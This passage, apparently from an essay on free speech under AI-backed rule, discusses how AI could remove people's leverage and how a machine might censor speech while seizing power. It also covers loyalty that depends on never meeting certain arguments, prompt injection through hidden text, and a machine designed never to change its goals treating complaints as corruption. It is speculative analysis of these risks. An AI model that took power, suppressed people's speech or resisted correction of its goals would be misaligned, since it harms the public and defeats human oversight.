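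Human rulers fear speech because it might reach the workers, soldiers and taxpayers they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose this leverage as AI takes over their work, even if no machine ever seizes power. People could then speak with complete freedom and still have no influence. In terms of the threshold models, joining a protest would be pointless however many others had joined, because the protesters would have nothing to withhold.

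Veitch expects the same loss of work to make authoritarian states less secure, because it would leave them with growing numbers of unemployed and disaffected citizens. That seems right for a government that still relies on human police, whose relatives are also losing their jobs. It is less convincing for a regime that needs no human workers or police, unless disaffected citizens can interfere with the machines.

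People might be able to interfere with the machines through speech. They can already get language models to ignore their instructions with carefully worded text, sometimes hidden in a web page or document. A machine that read everybody's messages would also read every such attempt. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible, though unlikely, that some AI systems would stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, in which case the regime might have to stop people from inventing or spreading them. Censorship would then protect the machines from the public, much as China's leaders in 1989 brought in troops from distant provinces who had spent less time among the protesters. The regime might delete a paragraph of apparent nonsense because it changed how the software behaved, but would have no reason to delete a call to gather in the square.

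A machine would also have more reason to suppress speech while it was taking power than afterwards. At first it would still need people to run power stations, make computer chips and repair roads, and any of them could strike. It would therefore face most of the dangers that a human dictator faces. Once it no longer needed these workers, it might relax its controls on speech.

A ruling machine's goals could matter more than what it needs to stay in power. Caplan observes in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A dictator could pass that aim on to a machine. Finnveden and colleagues list reverence for a particular religion among the values that an institution could preserve, and reverence for a dead leader could be preserved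 just as easily. The machine would then punish jokes about him for as long as it lasted, even though they posed no threat, because his orders included keeping people silent.

A machine whose task was to look after people would, by contrast, benefit from hearing their complaints. Punishing complaints would hide its failures from it, as it does for human dictators. Its original goals might also contain a mistake that no sensor could reveal, because the sensors would measure only what the designers had thought important. People could still point out the mistake, but a machine designed never to change its goals might treat the complaint as an attempt to corrupt it.
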